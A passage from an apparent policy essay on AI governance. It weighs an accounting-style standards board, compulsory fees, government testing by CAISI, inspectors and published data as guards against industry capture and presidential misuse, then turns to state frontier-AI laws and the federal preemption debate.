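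Gadinis prefers the model of international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a committee in London in 1973 to write them, and for a quarter of a century it ran like a club. The SEC then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators from several countries gained a veto over who could join the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. Gadinis proposes that a similar board write safety requirements for AI and that independent auditors check that developers meet them. He thinks this would work because developers already have safety frameworks, outside testers and review committees, and lack only someone independent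 to confirm that they follow their own procedures.

The proposal would make political control harder, since a president could not order the board to approve or reject a particular model. But the accountants' club reformed because a government agency withheld something the club wanted, and today's SEC answers to the president. The international board is also hard for one government to pack because several governments share the veto. An American AI board would not have that protection unless other countries joined. Accounting also had a serious failure when Enron collapsed in 2001. Its outside auditor, which the company paid, had approved misleading accounts, and Congress responded by creating a body under the SEC to inspect auditors.

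Gadinis also notes approvingly that the European Union's AI Act copied much of what companies had already built. The Chicago exchange was pleased with the 1921 Act for much the same reason, so someone worried about industry control would find this less reassuring.

### What each safeguard would do

In Saleuddin's history of the 1920s, the exchange helped to weaken the Grain Futures Act, but the public still gained from the trading records the Act produced. If AI oversight is similar, which is an inference from one case, a safeguard that fails to prevent capture is worth having if it leaves something useful behind.

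**Outside board members**, whom Thomas's July plan would put in the majority, reduce the developers' control. They could still be misled, because they would depend on the staff and the companies for technical facts. They might also pass strict rules that small developers can't afford, without meaning to help anyone. Whether they could resist the White House depends on who approves them. Thomas's April version gave that power to the supervising agency, which since *Slaughter* would give the president an indirect veto over them. Long, staggered terms would slow a takeover, though a president could wait for them to expire.

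**Compulsory fees** stop a developer from threatening to withdraw its money. They also free the body from annual budget votes, which a hostile Congress could use to cut its funding. But if members vote on the total, they can still underfund it together. How the bill is divided matters to small companies. If five members shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, the fixed cost in the earlier example. Charging by computing power used would put most of the bill on the largest developers. So would Thomas's levy on the companies that sell computing power, since they would pass it on to their biggest customers.

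**Agency review of rules** is the main defence against large members writing rules that suit themselves. Joseph Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that capture is a greater danger for a body with a handful of AI developers as members than for FINRA, which has 3,200 firms. Under his proposal, members could not set the threshold. An agency could rewrite binding rules and would have to review serious penalties before they took effect, and Congress would have to renew the system after five years. Hoefer works for an advocacy firm, but his recommendations would limit the industry's power.

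The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI in which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI could test six models in a quarter and developers submitted ten, four could legally be released untested. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that CAISI works through agreements with the developers and is not independent of their influence. More money and stronger powers would help with both problems, but they would also make CAISI more useful to a president who wanted to punish a company. Requiring written reasons for decisions and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce that danger, and would improve on what happened in June.

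**Published data** would help against all three kinds of misuse. If the body had to publish the tests it ran, the incidents developers reported and the length of every delay, outsiders could see whether it went easy on its largest members or held up a critic of the president for longer than a supporter. The statute would have to require publication, because Secretaries of Agriculture twice suspended the grain reports after the exchanges complained. Some test results would have to stay secret, such as the steps by which a model helped to design a weapon, and a captured body would have a reason to stretch that exception. Publication also works slowly. Thirteen years passed between the first grain reports and the 1936 Act, and a dangerous model might leave far less time.

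**Inspectors inside firms** would weaken the developers' control over information. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily, and Gadinis reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a month with unreleased models at four developers in the spring of 2026. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes embarrassing, so inspectors would need a legal right to enter and to report without the company's approval. They might still grow too close to the staff they worked beside. The nuclear industry's inspection institute limits this risk by bringing in staff from other plants for each visit. Permanent inspectors would be a much heavier burden for a small developer than for Google. Inspectors employed by the government would also see private data and unpublished research, which a president could search for something to use against a company.

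### State laws and preemption

State laws are the only safeguard that no federal body could weaken by itself. Three states had passed laws on frontier developers by the end of 2026. The dates and duties in the table come from The Paypers and, for Illinois, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
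| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports within 72 hours, for large developers with revenue above $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

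A company that had won over the federal regulator would still have to answer to California, New York and Illinois, and a president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general. The revenue threshold in New York's law also exempts startups. At that threshold, a fixed cost of $20 million would be 4 percent of revenue, a nuisance but hardly a barrier.

These laws leave much undone. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, whose author promotes independent testing, the laws leave developers "grading their own homework." The Illinois audits will partly address this in 2028. Gadinis writes that California registered outside inspectors in September but that they still have no written standard to inspect against. State legislators are also open to lobbying, and the campaign against Bores targeted the sponsor of a state law.

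The case for preempting state AI laws is the cost of complying with them. A developer sells the same model in every state, so it has to follow each change in each state's law. Hoefer points out that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026. Sacks's argument about small companies is fair here, since fifty sets of rules would hurt them most.

The 2025 attempts to preempt state AI laws offered little in return. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A draft executive order against state laws leaked in November. Nguyen, in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, saw it as an attempt to make Sacks the gatekeeper of American AI policy. In December President Trump signed a version directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Amodei objects that these efforts would have blocked state regulation without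 replacing it with a federal law. He wants a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety, but he would accept federal preemption on ordinary matters such as labels on AI-generated content, deepfakes and child safety.

The grain exchanges' experience favours Amodei's side of this argument. The Grain Futures Act overrode Kansas's criminal law but left the federal agency almost powerless against manipulation until 1936. An AI law could avoid this gap by overriding a state's rule only where a federal rule on the same subject was already in force, and by restoring the state's rule if the federal one lapsed. Companies would still face different state rules on everything else, and would have a reason to want the federal body to work.
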